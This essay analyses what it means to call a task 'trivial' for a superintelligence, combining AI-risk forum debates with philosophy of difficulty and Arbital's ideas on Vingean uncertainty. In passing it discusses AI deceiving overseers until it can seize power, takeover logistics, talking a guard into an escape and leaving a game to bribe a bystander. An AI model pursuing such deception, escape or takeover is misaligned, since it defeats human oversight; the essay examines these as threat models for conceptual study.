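# What it means to call a task trivial for a much more capable agent

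## What people mean when they call a task trivial for a superintelligence

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive domain. Writers on the risks of advanced AI often call tasks such as designing molecular machines or deceiving its overseers "trivial" for a superintelligence. If deceiving overseers is trivial for a system, better oversight is hardly worth funding, but if deception is possible and takes great effort, better oversight might hold for years. Critics answer that the word is empty because nobody has specified what the agent can do, so no failure could count against the claim.

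### The word in use

One example comes from *The Problem*, a 2025 essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI studies the dangers of superintelligence and wants governments to halt work towards it. MIRI thinks developers cannot learn an AI's real goals by watching how it behaves, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would act nice until it had a chance to seize power. Even fairly unintelligent humans can typically manage that strategy, so a superintelligence "trivially clears that bar".

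The argument is that if weaker agents can do something, a stronger one can too. This works only if the stronger agent faces the same task. A man who hides his ambitions has colleagues who cannot look inside his head, whereas an AI's developers can inspect its internals and rerun it as often as they like. MIRI replies that researchers still understand very little of what they find there. That may well be true, but it is a claim about the overseers, and the superintelligence's abilities do not establish it.

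A looser use appears on the online forum LessWrong, in the thread *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us?* The "homework" is working out how to make an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had often said that AI could not do this for us, while OpenAI's safety strategy at the time depended on the opposite view. One commenter wrote that, "trivially", any AI smart enough to be truly dangerous is smart enough to solve the problem. Another questioned whether this was trivial, since an AI might become far better than humans at persuasion before it even matched them at safety research. The first commenter conceded that "trivial" was an overstatement and called the claim "overwhelmingly likely" instead.

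The retreat from the first version to the second is bigger than it looks. In the first, the conclusion followed from the meaning of "dangerous", so there was nothing to investigate, whereas the second is a forecast that evidence about uneven skills can change. Neither version implies that alignment would be easy for the AI, because "trivially" described the inference rather than the work. "Overwhelmingly likely" also describes how confident the commenter is that the AI has the ability, not how often the AI would succeed. Someone can be 99% sure that a climber is able to reach a summit and still expect her to turn back on half her attempts.

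The effort and time a task would take are central to a discussion under Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), a post about scenarios in which a small team's program becomes superintelligent within days, weeks or months. A commenter objected that much of the fear of AI takeover rests on a hidden assumption that logistics is trivial for a superintelligence. The commenter argued that chips and electricity depend on long supply chains, and that a takeover that broke those chains would cut off the AI's own supplies. Someone replied by imagining that every human had dropped dead and left behind one very able AI with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The replier granted that running a chip off a solar panel was "not completely trivial", but said a resourceful electrical engineer could do it with car batteries and wire. The commenter then accepted that such an AI could rebuild industry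 from scratch, though painfully and slowly, and the replier had already conceded that it would take a long while, so both were describing a task that was possible for the AI but not trivial.

Some people also call tasks trivial for much weaker machines. In *Noosphere89's Shortform*, a thread of short notes, one reader replied to Noosphere89 that killing nearly everyone would be trivial for even a few "unintelligent AIs" as mobile as humans. The reader argued that human conspirators have to trust accomplices, who may inform on them, while AIs do not. Even without that obstacle, the AIs would still need weapons and supplies and would face armed resistance. Another reader in the same thread thought superhuman AIs could replace human industry only "with major effort".

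### Task, agent, capability, superintelligence

Several of these exchanges go wrong because the parties have different tasks or different agents in mind.

A task is a goal together with the conditions of the attempt: what the agent starts with, what it may use, how long it has, and what counts as success. Changing the conditions makes it a different task, so hiding one's intentions from colleagues is a different task from hiding them from engineers who can rewind the conversation. A task can also be defined too broadly for us to say whether it is trivial. One contributor to the alignment-homework thread pointed out that the question has no clear answer until someone specifies which work "alignment" covers. AIs were already generating test data and doing simple coding for safety researchers, but deep, creative work across several fields might require an AI as general as a human mind.

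An agent is whatever attempts the task, whether a person, a company or a program. It does not need feelings or desires. MIRI's example of goal-oriented behaviour is Stockfish, a chess program that keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does. That behaviour is enough for Stockfish to count as an agent when we ask how hard a task is.

Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. On a given task, it has two parts: the success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, and the resources the agent uses per attempt. Capability is distinct from willingness and from other people's ability to make use of it. The commenter who gave up "trivial" had wanted to point out this second distinction. Another contributor to that thread remarked that language models of the day were more likely to write correct code if the user added a line promising a $200 tip.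 The models could already write the code, but an ordinary request did not reliably get them to do so.

Definitions of superintelligence compare it with people. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creativity in science (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* entry). MIRI's definition is slightly stronger, requiring an AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. A still stronger definition uses the combined intellect of humanity as the benchmark, which is far above the best individual. Humanity regularly builds modern chip factories, but no engineer could build one alone, and an agent that met Bostrom's definition might not be able to either.

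All of these set a minimum level of ability for the agent. They don't specify how far the agent exceeds that minimum or how well it would do at a task no human has ever done, which is the kind of task people most often call trivial for it.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls a task trivial for an agent may mean that the agent almost always succeeds, that success takes the agent almost no effort, that the task requires no new discovery, or that the answer looks obvious once somebody has found it. The four are often true together, but not always, as with a long multiplication such as 4,738 × 6,295 = 29,825,710.

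For a child who has learned the method at school, the task is routine in the sense that she knows every step. She has to work out sixteen single-digit products, then carry and add. If she gets each product right 98% of the time and her slips are independent, the chance that all sixteen are right is 0.98 to the sixteenth power, or about 72%. Mistakes in carrying and adding would lower it further, so she would get the answer wrong more than a quarter of the time.

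An accountant who does sums with a pencil and checks her work is nearly always right. One sum takes her perhaps two minutes, which is negligible, but a thousand take more than 33 hours, even if her success rate on each sum stays the same. She is also less reliable over the whole batch than on a single sum. If she has a 99.9% chance of getting each sum right, her chance of getting all thousand right is only about 37%.

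A pocket calculator, which is an agent only in a loose sense because someone has to press the keys, does the arithmetic reliably and with little computation. It doesn't have to find a method, because its designers already built one into the circuits. But a basic calculator has no function for a slightly different task, such as finding which pairs of four-digit numbers multiply to 29,825,710.

An agent may also need to make a discovery to do a task and still do it reliably. A gifted child who hasn't been taught long multiplication might work out that she can split 6,295 into 6,000, 200, 90 and 5, multiply by each and add the results. This is a discovery, at least for her, and she may get her sums right from then on. Claims about superintelligence usually describe this kind of success. People who call the design of molecular machines trivial for a superintelligence mean that it would make the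 necessary discoveries quickly and without fail, not that the design is already in a textbook. That is a much stronger claim than saying that no discoveries are needed.

The last of the four meanings comes from mathematicians, who will call a theorem trivial once they have a proof and can see why it had to be true, even if the proof took decades to find. The child's trick of splitting 6,295 is trivial in this sense to anyone who understands that multiplication distributes over addition, but understanding this doesn't make carrying errors any less frequent. How obvious an answer looks once written down is also poor evidence of how hard it was to find.

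The first two of the four are the most useful pair because an observer can measure both. In this working sense, a task is trivial for an agent when the agent almost always succeeds and the time, resources and risk involved are negligible for that agent. What counts as negligible depends on the agent, since a month of computing in a large data centre is a small expense for a government but far more than a student can afford. A task is hard but possible when the agent can succeed but often fails, or must spend substantial time or resources or take substantial risk. A task can be easier than another without being trivial. For example, MIRI notes that giving an AI ten times the computing power can be a matter of connecting ten times as many processors. MIRI says this is sometimes "not literally trivial", but is easier than widening the human birth canal, which was one of the things that held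 back the evolution of larger brains.

### Three positions

People can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether "trivial" does any work when the agent is a superintelligence.

According to the no-content objection, calling a task "trivial for a superintelligence" conveys no information because it rules nothing out. Anyone can check what is trivial for a calculator by using one, but there is no superintelligence to test, and the usual definitions place it above humans without fixing how far. Suppose a very capable AI appears and fails to design a molecular machine. Whoever called the design trivial can reply that this was not a real superintelligence, and nothing in those definitions blocks the reply. Some people build the reply in from the start. One forum commenter held that a system is not a superintelligence if it can neither bring about a utopia nor explain how to build a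 system that would. The objection does not depend on low expectations of AI. A person can expect machines far beyond any human and still hold that only a statement of what those machines can do is informative, and that such a statement makes the word "superintelligence" unnecessary.

Those who defend the word accept the demand and try to meet it. MIRI suggests picturing, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed. They would do about 192 years of thinking each week, and MIRI speaks of two hundred years of scientific progress in that time. Calling a task trivial then means that such a nation would almost always succeed at it with little time or effort. That could be false. For example, a hypothetical project might need ten years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments to run. The nation would finish the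 thinking in under nine hours but would still have to wait the full year. MIRI accepts that faster thinking doesn't speed up everything, just as a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster. It adds that good thinkers find ways to need fewer tests, as the designers of space probes do when they plan carefully and run cheap simulations. How much waiting they could save is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer yet. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asks for estimates of this kind in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*: how long a given AI would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need. It complains that almost nobody is producing them. On this view, "trivial" is shorthand for an estimate that a task would take very little time or few resources, and people can respond to careless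 use of the word by asking for the numbers.

A third group thinks the dispute matters little, because a task can be dangerous without being trivial for the agent that attempts it. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work, so even a modest chance on each might be enough. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, as relatively small leads in science, technology and planning have repeatedly been for groups of humans. The commenter on logistics, who also thinks that AI could take over in the long run, would still keep the distinction. If takeover requires a lot of effort and resources from the AI, it also takes time, and whether humans have weeks or years affects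 which precautions are worth building.

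## What makes a task hard for someone

The working sense of "trivial" combines two measures: how often the agent succeeds, and how much effort or other resources it needs to succeed. Philosophers who write about difficulty have mostly tried to explain it with only one of these. They want a theory of difficulty because it bears on praise and blame. Other things equal, a difficult feat is a greater achievement than an easy one, and we are slower to blame someone who fails at something difficult. Their examples are violinists, footballers and people moving furniture, but a theory of difficulty should also apply to a chess program.

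### Effort

The philosopher Gwen Bradford gave the subject its first long treatment in her book *Achievement* (2015). She argues that an activity is difficult if and only if it requires enough intense effort, and that other features, such as complexity, make it difficult only by making people try harder. One of her examples, recounted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is conversation in one's native language, which is exceedingly complex but easy for ordinary speakers because it takes them no effort.

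Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, answers with the story of a dying boy who asks his father to chop down a tree, make it into firewood and build a bonfire, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task takes more effort, since the mother would be trying hard at softball anyway. But if both parents fail, we excuse the mother more readily, because home runs are difficult in a way that chopping wood is not. Similarly, some Olympic dives rank as more difficult than others even though all of them demand the diver's full concentration. A defender of Bradford could say that the extra effort went into learning the harder dives. Von Kriegstein replies that a diver may master a dive only through a sudden insight that effort could not force, and that the dive itself is difficult, not just the training.

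Bradford does not define effort. Massin (2024), in *The nature and difficulty of physical efforts*, says an agent makes a physical effort when it applies force to something with the aim of moving it or keeping it still. This definition does not mention muscles or brains, so a robot with a motor can make an effort. Massin doubts that anyone can define difficulty itself, but he represents what it depends on with a ratio from sports science: the force an agent exerts against resistance divided by the greatest force it could exert. In his example, an adult and a child lift the same pumpkin. If the pumpkin weighs 100 newtons, and the child can lift at most 125 newtons and the adult 500, they exert the same force, but the lift is harder for the child because she uses 80% of her strength and the adult uses only 20%.

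In *Difficulty, effort, and ability*, Dunkle (2025) describes difficult actions that the ratio misses. A scholar who struggles to understand a philosophy article exerts almost no force. A man with an arthritic shoulder finds it difficult to raise his arm because it hurts, though no external object is pushing against it. Massin anticipated mental cases like the scholar's and suggests extending the idea of a force to mental life, so that someone who resists chocolate exerts one non-physical force against another. He says this would require a formal theory of such forces.

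### The chance of success

Von Kriegstein himself proposes that an activity is difficult to the degree that an adult of average capabilities would be likely to fail at it. Most people succeed much less often at hitting home runs than at firewood, so the boy's mother has the more difficult task. He keeps effort as a second kind of difficulty and suspects that the greatest achievements are difficult in both ways.

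The obvious counterexample is the lottery, where winning is very unlikely but "difficult" seems the wrong word for it. Von Kriegstein accepts that winning is difficult, because doing it on purpose would take clairvoyance and is therefore too difficult for any of us. An actual winner gets no credit because she did not win through competence.

Tasks that people reliably complete are more troublesome for von Kriegstein. Hendrickx (2025) points out in *Difficulty* that a competent adult with pen and paper can reliably multiply 12 by 13 and 1,237 by 1,923, but the second is more difficult. The philosopher Dana Nelkin, whom von Kriegstein quotes, imagines a woman called Drew who has to make a great effort to refuse another drink, but has so much willpower that the odds are 99 to 1 that she will refuse. Von Kriegstein has to attribute the difficulty in these cases to effort.

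To judge only whether a task is trivial for someone, we can consider both the effort it takes and the probability of success. Drew nearly always manages to refuse the drink, but the effort involved means that refusing is not trivial for her, which a test based only on success would miss. Effort alone is not enough either, because trying to hit two home runs takes no extra effort for the mother, yet she is unlikely to succeed, so the task is not trivial for her.

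Dunkle defines the difficulty of an action as the lowest level of ability that is enough to perform it reliably. An agent's level of ability is the share of relevant possible situations in which she succeeds when she means to, a definition he adapts from the philosopher Romy Jaster. Suppose a cycling club ranks ten climbs by how many members can finish them, from most to fewest. One rider finishes only the first two climbs and, with a strong tailwind, the seventh. Another finishes the first seven. The difficulty of the seventh climb is 0.7, the second rider's level, rather than the first rider's 0.3, because a rider's success counts only if she can also finish most of the less demanding climbs, which rules out flukes.

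This account works well for tasks that effort can hinder. Dunkle describes a woman who gets further from a meditative state the harder she tries, and a painter who produces a masterpiece in a burst of inspiration. Both tasks require a lot of ability, however much effort they involve. The account has more trouble with a task that is unusually difficult for one person. If the meditator has a far stronger urge to strain than other people, meditation is harder for her, although it requires the same ability. Dunkle replies that we can describe her action more narrowly, as meditating while overcoming a strong urge to strain, and that this requires more ability. He admits the result is less elegant. The narrower description also includes a trait of the agent, which makes it harder to compare two agents at the same task.

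### Difficult for whom

Philosophers who write about difficulty widely accept that nothing is difficult without qualification. For any activity that seems difficult, we can imagine an alien who would find it easy. When people call climbing Everest difficult, they implicitly mean difficult for human beings. Philosophers disagree about whose difficulty matters. Agent-relative difficulty depends on who attempts the task. Agent-neutral difficulty stays the same whoever attempts the task, either because it is set by a reference group, such as average adults, or because it is a property of the task itself, such as the number of steps any algorithm would need.

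Von Kriegstein argues for agent-neutral difficulty from the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. Messi does more difficult things on the pitch than an amateur does, which is part of why his achievements are greater. But the amateur may try just as hard, so Messi's play may be no harder for him than the amateur's is for the amateur. Messi's years of training do not explain the difference either, because some semi-professional player has surely worked as hard and remained mediocre. Messi's feats are more difficult only by a standard that applies to both players.

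Bradford discusses a similar case, in which the violinist Jascha Heifetz plays Paganini's caprices without effort. She says the performance is difficult, and an achievement, relative to talented violinists in general, but is neither for Heifetz. Von Kriegstein objects that the performance must be Heifetz's achievement if it is anyone's, since he was the one playing.

In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle (2019) tries to measure difficulty by the average competitor's effort instead of the agent's own. On this account, a task is difficult if the average competitor would need more effort for it than for an average task of the same sort. Heifetz's ease therefore doesn't diminish his achievement, since other violinists would have to strain. A writer also can't make his essay a greater achievement by injecting himself with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, because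 his rivals do not write in pain.

This account needs competitors, and an outstanding performer may have none. Dunkle imagines the sprinter Usain Bolt breaking his own record so often that everyone else gives up the 100 metres, and answers that Bolt would then be competing with his earlier self. He also accepts that the choice of competitors can change whether a task counts as difficult, since a piece that is difficult for professional violinists may be routine for virtuosos. He raises a more serious problem in his later paper. If great painters typically work from inspiration, then even the average painter would need little effort to produce a great painting, so great paintings would be easy by any measure based on effort.

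Bradford's readers disagree about whether she thinks difficulty depends on the agent. Von Kriegstein calls her account entirely agent-relative. An unsigned paper, *Agents and Achievement*, attributes to her an "Absolute View" on which the effort an activity requires is "the same regardless of the agent". Taken literally, that cannot be her view, because she says Heifetz needs no effort for a piece that is hard work for other violinists. The passages her critics quote suggest that the absolute part is the threshold the agent's own effort has to exceed, which is the same for everyone. In one that Dunkle quotes, difficult things require intense effort "greater than the average intense effort" for activities of that kind.

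Bradford also rejects measuring effort as a percentage of what the agent could do. She compares two runners who cover the same distance at the same pace, Steph at 80% of her maximum effort and Betty at 60%. She says Betty's ability to try harder is irrelevant to how difficult her present run is. On this evidence, von Kriegstein is right that Bradford's difficulty is agent-relative, and "absolute" describes only the scale and the threshold. Bradford and Massin both explain difficulty by effort, but Massin's ratio is the kind of percentage Bradford rejects.

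### Practice and training

Hendrickx starts from the distinction in psychology between automatic and controlled processes. Automatic processes, such as recognising a friend's face, are fast and inflexible. Controlled processes, such as rotating a shape in one's mind, are slower and more flexible, and working memory limits how many a person can run at once. On this view, a task's difficulty for an agent is proportional to the share of her capacity for control that she would have to devote to it to succeed.

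Hendrickx's best example is learning. A child first adds 5 and 3 by counting on her fingers. Later she remembers that one hand has five fingers and counts on from there, and an adult recalls the answer. Each stage demands less control than the one before, so the sum gets easier. He argues that other theories only redescribe this change as less effort or more frequent success.

One objection is that people can choose needlessly laborious methods. George, for example, tries to pick up a glass with his feet and complains that it takes all his concentration. Hendrickx replies that difficulty depends on the least demanding method available to the agent, which for George is to use his hands. If George had lost his arms, picking up the glass would be difficult for him. Home runs are harder to account for, because much of a professional batter's swing is automatic after practice, yet most of his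 swings don't produce a home run. The batter pays the same attention when he misses, which counts against the reply a defender could make that hitting well takes intense attention.

The 2026 essay *Embarrassingly Solved Problems* applies a related idea to language models, calling a problem easy for a model when it is densely represented in the text the model was trained on. What is easy in this sense varies between models, since a problem may be common in one model's training data and rare in another's. Density helps explain an ability but does not measure it. A model trained on a hundred chess primers may correctly recite the method for an endgame, then leave its rook where the enemy king can take it. A pocket calculator multiplies reliably without training on any examples. Density is therefore evidence about problems that people have often solved in writing, which do not include the design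 of molecular machines.

### One endgame, two players

King and rook against a lone king is one of the first endgames that chess players learn. With the move, the stronger side can force mate from almost any position in at most 16 moves, using the rook to confine the enemy king while its own king approaches to help. A player may claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves with no capture or pawn move, so the stronger side has far more moves than it needs. Beginners still fail to win because they lose the rook, give stalemate (leaving the enemy king with no legal move but not in check) or make no progress until the fifty moves run out. Suppose a novice who knows only the rules wins 6 games out of 20, while a strong engine wins every time in a fraction of a second.

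| What fixes difficulty | The novice's mate | The engine's mate |
|---|---|---|
| Intense effort that the agent feels (Bradford) | Difficult | Not difficult, if the engine feels nothing |
| Share of the agent's greatest force (Massin) | Easy, since the pieces are light | Easy, or the ratio does not apply |
| Chance that an average adult fails (von Kriegstein) | Difficult | Just as difficult |
| Ability that success requires (Dunkle, later paper) | High among novices | Low among engines |
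| Effort that rivals would need (Dunkle, earlier paper) | Probably difficult, with novices as rivals | Easy, with engines as rivals |
| Share of the agent's capacity for control (Hendrickx) | Difficult | Easy, if the engine looks the move up |

Most people would call the mate trivial for the engine. By von Kriegstein's test, the engine still does something difficult, as Heifetz does when he plays the caprices. These judgments are compatible because the mate can be difficult for average adults and trivial for the engine. Von Kriegstein also says that Heifetz is very likely to succeed at the caprices, and he could say the same of the engine and the mate.

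Bradford's account gives the expected answer for a bad reason. A chess engine presumably feels no strain either when it checkmates with a rook or when it loses to a stronger engine. Everything it attempts, including what it always fails at, would therefore count as not difficult. If "trivial" meant "without felt effort", calling a task trivial for a machine would give no information about the task.

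Hendrickx's verdict depends on how the engine works. For each side to move, the three pieces can be placed in at most 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 ways, so a program can store the best move for every position and look it up, much as an adult recalls that 5 and 3 make 8. Another program might search ahead, which looks more like controlled thought. But the distinction between recall and controlled thought comes from human psychology, and it is unclear how it applies to such a program.

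The stored table also raises a problem that von Kriegstein leaves open. Most people cannot afford an expensive car, but a rich child who buys one has not done anything difficult. Von Kriegstein wants to say that wealth makes a task less difficult, whereas talent lets an agent do more difficult things. The two are hard to tell apart in a machine, because the table could count as part of the engine's skill or as something its programmers gave it. The same goes for a superintelligence and its data centre. We can judge whether a task is trivial for the agent without settling this, provided we say whether the agent has the table or the data centre when it starts.

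### What a machine spends

Felt strain can't be used to measure a machine's effort, but an observer can count the positions a chess engine examines or measure the time or energy it uses. These measures can overstate how hard a position is, because an engine with ten seconds for each move may run its processors at full capacity for all ten, even if the position is simple. Dunkle describes a person who keeps stripping the bolts while assembling flat-pack furniture, and so works far harder than the furniture requires. A better measure for the engine is the least computation it needs to win, which an experimenter can find by halving the time per move until the engine starts to miss the checkmate.

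Bradford and Massin's disagreement about percentages applies here too. Suppose the engine needs to examine a million positions. A laptop that examines a million a second takes one second, and a server that examines a hundred million a second takes a hundredth of a second. Both do the same amount of work, but it is a much smaller part of what the server can do in a second. *Can we measure effort in cognitive tasks* also defines effort by both the task's demand and the agent's capacity, and proposes estimating the two statistically from test results.

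*Agents and Achievement* reports Bradford's objection to percentages, in which a fairy secretly gives Betty ten times her usual capacity for effort for five minutes of a run. On the percentage view, those minutes become much less difficult, although Betty notices no change. *Agents and Achievement* replies that a runner would have to notice. But a computer might well be in Betty's position. If a technician adds nine identical processors to a machine that has one, the old calculation takes up a tenth of the machine's capacity but is otherwise unchanged. The calculation now takes up a smaller share of what the agent could be doing if the new processors can do other useful work, but nothing has changed if they can only sit idle. This favours percentages for judging whether what a task uses up is negligible to an agent, as long as they leave out capacity that the agent cannot use.

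Whether a task is trivial for an agent depends on the agent's abilities when the attempt begins. The years that programmers may have spent building the engine, like the years Heifetz spent practising, don't count towards the task's difficulty. People who have to build the agent first face a different task, which may be very hard.

### Is "trivial for" a coherent relation?

"Trivial for" relates a task to an agent, much as "light enough for" relates an object to the person lifting it. Once we fix the task and its conditions, whether the agent nearly always succeeds with negligible effort is a question of fact. The argument about aliens shows that the phrase is incomplete until we name an agent, but it doesn't show that the phrase is meaningless.

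"Trivial for a superintelligence", however, refers to a class of agents that could differ enormously, not to a particular agent. The speaker might mean that the task would be trivial for every superintelligence, or only for some possible one. A single superintelligence that found the task hard would refute the first claim, as long as both sides had agreed beforehand which systems qualify. The second claim is much weaker, and no number of failures would refute it, since a more capable system might always do better. The objection that such claims have no content is strongest against someone who asserts the first and retreats to the second when challenged.

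Dunkle would normally judge a task's difficulty relative to all past, present and future agents, though he also allows imaginary groups, as in "difficult for a superhero". He thinks only possible actions have a difficulty, so bending a spoon with one's mind is neither easy nor difficult. Von Kriegstein, by contrast, thinks some activities are impossible for an agent because they are too difficult. On either view, an impossible task isn't trivial for anyone, so if nobody has ever performed a task, a person who calls it trivial has to show that it is possible.

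Neither "almost every time" nor "negligible" has an exact cut-off. The novice wins 6 games out of 20 at first, perhaps 19 out of 20 after some lessons, and practically every game after a year, but no single game made the mate trivial for her. In *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, Storrs-Fox (2023) discusses work that treats abilities as fallible to different degrees. If so, any sharp line would be arbitrary. The categories are therefore coarse, but they are still useful because the novice's first week and the engine's performance are both far from the boundary.

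The word "trivial" is a poor guide near the boundary between trivial and non-trivial tasks. A chess player who mates 99% of the time should expect to fail in five endings out of 500, which hardly matters in casual games but matters a lot if one draw would knock her out of a tournament. People arguing about such a case would do better to state the success rate and the effort required. Many disputes about advanced AI concern cases that differ much more widely. One AI might deceive its overseers 999 times in 1,000 with almost no effort, and another might manage it once in 20 attempts after weeks of preparation. Deception is trivial for the first and hard but possible for the second, wherever we draw the line.

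## What can be known about an agent whose moves cannot be predicted

The no-content objection has four steps:

1. People who call a task trivial for a superintelligence describe the agent only as far more capable than us.
2. When a critic points to an obstacle, they can suppose that the agent is more capable still and so overcomes it.
3. Therefore no obstacle counts against their claim.
4. A claim that no obstacle counts against predicts nothing about how an attempt would go.

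Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence locked in a cell could trivially talk any guard into opening the door. A critic objects that some guards are stubborn, and the claimant replies that a superintelligence would find the right words. The critic adds that the guard is wearing earplugs, and the claimant replies that it would get his attention some other way. The claimant has said nothing about guards or persuasion, and could answer every further objection the same way.

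The claim is circular if the person making it decides that an agent was not a superintelligence only after the agent has failed. "A superintelligence could talk its way out" then means only that an agent able to talk its way out could do so.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an article on a website that explains ideas about AI safety, deliberately leaves the word "advanced" informal. It uses the word for AIs powerful enough to need special safety methods and to be decisive in large-scale events, because if a program is building a shell of solar collectors around a star, it hardly matters whether a philosopher would call it intelligent. This is a sensible way to decide which systems deserve attention, but if an AI has to be decisive in world events to count as advanced, then the claim that an advanced AI would be decisive in world events is true by definition and tells us nothing new.

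Vagueness is a milder fault than lack of content, because people can make a vague claim precise but have to replace one that rules nothing out. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) complains that key concepts in the argument for extinction risk are vague, such as "control", "power" and "alignment with human values". If the vagueness matters, she writes, the worry might turn out like the "population bomb", a compelling abstract argument that did not fit reality. But she guesses that closer study would clarify the concepts without endangering the argument. Because her complaint is about vagueness, it gives the no-content objection only limited support.

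Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accusing Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares of building untestable theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings". They mainly target a claim about what future AIs would want, but their standard of evidence also suits claims about how hard tasks would be for those AIs. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing superintelligence, and ask instead for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier and weaker systems. Predictions about chess computers are of this kind.

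### Knowing the result but not the moves

The novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that nobody could write it. An author would have to be as smart as the character to know exactly what the character would do. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, we can still know some things about agents smarter than us. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which moves a smarter agent will make while being more confident of the outcome.

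The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves. If they could have, they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves. But they knew that it would try to win, because they had written the procedure it used to compare moves.

Arbital separates the two kinds of knowledge with a thought experiment. An amateur plays Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each 5%. She then plays RandomBlue, which picks each move at random, using the probabilities she would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves in that position. On any single turn, her forecasts for the two opponents are identical, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good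 chance against RandomBlue.

She should also react differently to surprising moves from the two players. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, it has rated that move above the one she thought best, so it has probably seen something she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably picked a bad one at random, and she can expect to win sooner. She therefore knows something about Deep Blue that her forecasts of its next move don't contain. Arbital explains that this is possible only because her thinking power is limited and she cannot trace every continuation of the game from her beliefs about each position.

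In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) considers whether his belief that Kasparov was a better chess player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", had any content. He was too weak a player to tell their moves apart, and would have guessed the same move for either of them in any position. He answers that he expected Kasparov to beat Mr. G, and that the better he thought Kasparov was, the more probability he put on that result. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against his belief.

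This answers the objection for chess, because the claim now rules something out. It also shows that "confident of the outcome" has to come with a number. In 1997 Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three, after losing a match to him the year before. Beating an amateur was trivial for Deep Blue, while beating Kasparov was hard but possible. The programmers knew in both cases that the machine would try to win, but they could not work out from that alone which opponent it would beat every time.

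Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that such predictions were special. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will finish, without mentioning a goal. But the odds a weak player assigns to each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he will win, as RandomBlue shows.

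A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. If the thermostat is set to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader added that we know how a thermostat works and almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but his record shows that he can beat ordinary masters, so we predict that he will. The prediction depends on that record of ability. A thermostat wired to a small heater will not keep a room at 20°C in a blizzard, however consistently it switches the heater on.

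### What the prediction needs

Yudkowsky gives a more familiar example: a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive even though he can't predict any of the turns, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city. To make the same prediction about a superintelligence, we need to know its goal, that the domain leaves room for superior skill, and have evidence that the agent is superior in that domain.

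The goal is the easiest of these to supply when we argue about a task's difficulty. Whether an agent can do the task is separate from whether it wants to, so we can assume that it tries.

Room for skill is not guaranteed. In tic-tac-toe, a child who knows the basic strategy can draw every game, so the best chess player in the world cannot beat her, and neither can a superintelligence. Anyone who reasoned that the superintelligence is far smarter and will therefore win would be wrong every time. The skill ceiling, the best performance that any agent could reach, is one that a child can reach too. (For some other tasks, mathematicians and physicists can prove that the ceiling is low.)

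Grace calls the gap between human performance and the best possible performance "headroom". She thinks machines could not solve Rubik's cubes much more reliably than people do, and that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be. She considers it an open question how much headroom there is in the domains that would matter in a conflict with AI, but guesses there is a lot. Arbital similarly calls a problem "rich" if more computing power keeps producing better solutions. Some enormous problems are not rich. For example, a combination lock may have a trillion settings, but if a near miss feels the same as any other failure, being clever doesn't help an agent that can only turn the dial.

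Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out a loophole. A computer that keeps drawing at tic-tac-toe might use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. That is a different task from playing tic-tac-toe well, and many replies to obstacles quietly make the same kind of switch. For example, someone who claims that a prisoner could talk a guard round may, when told that the guard is wearing earplugs, claim instead that the prisoner could get out somehow. A discussion of what is trivial should state the conditions and keep to them. Anyone who relies on a low ceiling for safety also has to show that the agent cannot leave the game.

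Evidence of superiority is the hardest to get. Kasparov had a record against chess masters, but a superintelligence has no record at anything. By definition, it would beat humans at cognitive tasks that humans perform and that leave room for improvement. But for a task that nobody has ever performed, beating humans might mean succeeding every time or only once in a thousand attempts.

### Options that nobody has thought of

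Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot imagine or search all its options. Deep Blue is uncontainable for most of us because it plays better than we do. But an agent that is less competent than a human overall can also surprise us by searching a part of the problem that humans handle badly. A chess program that makes baffling moves may be losing. An agent's unpredictability is therefore not evidence that it is better than us.

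In the strong form, the agent knows facts that we don't, and we would not recognise its plan as a solution even if we saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a scheme to bring in cold water from the river. If someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner but didn't explain it or run one, they would have no reason to think it would work.

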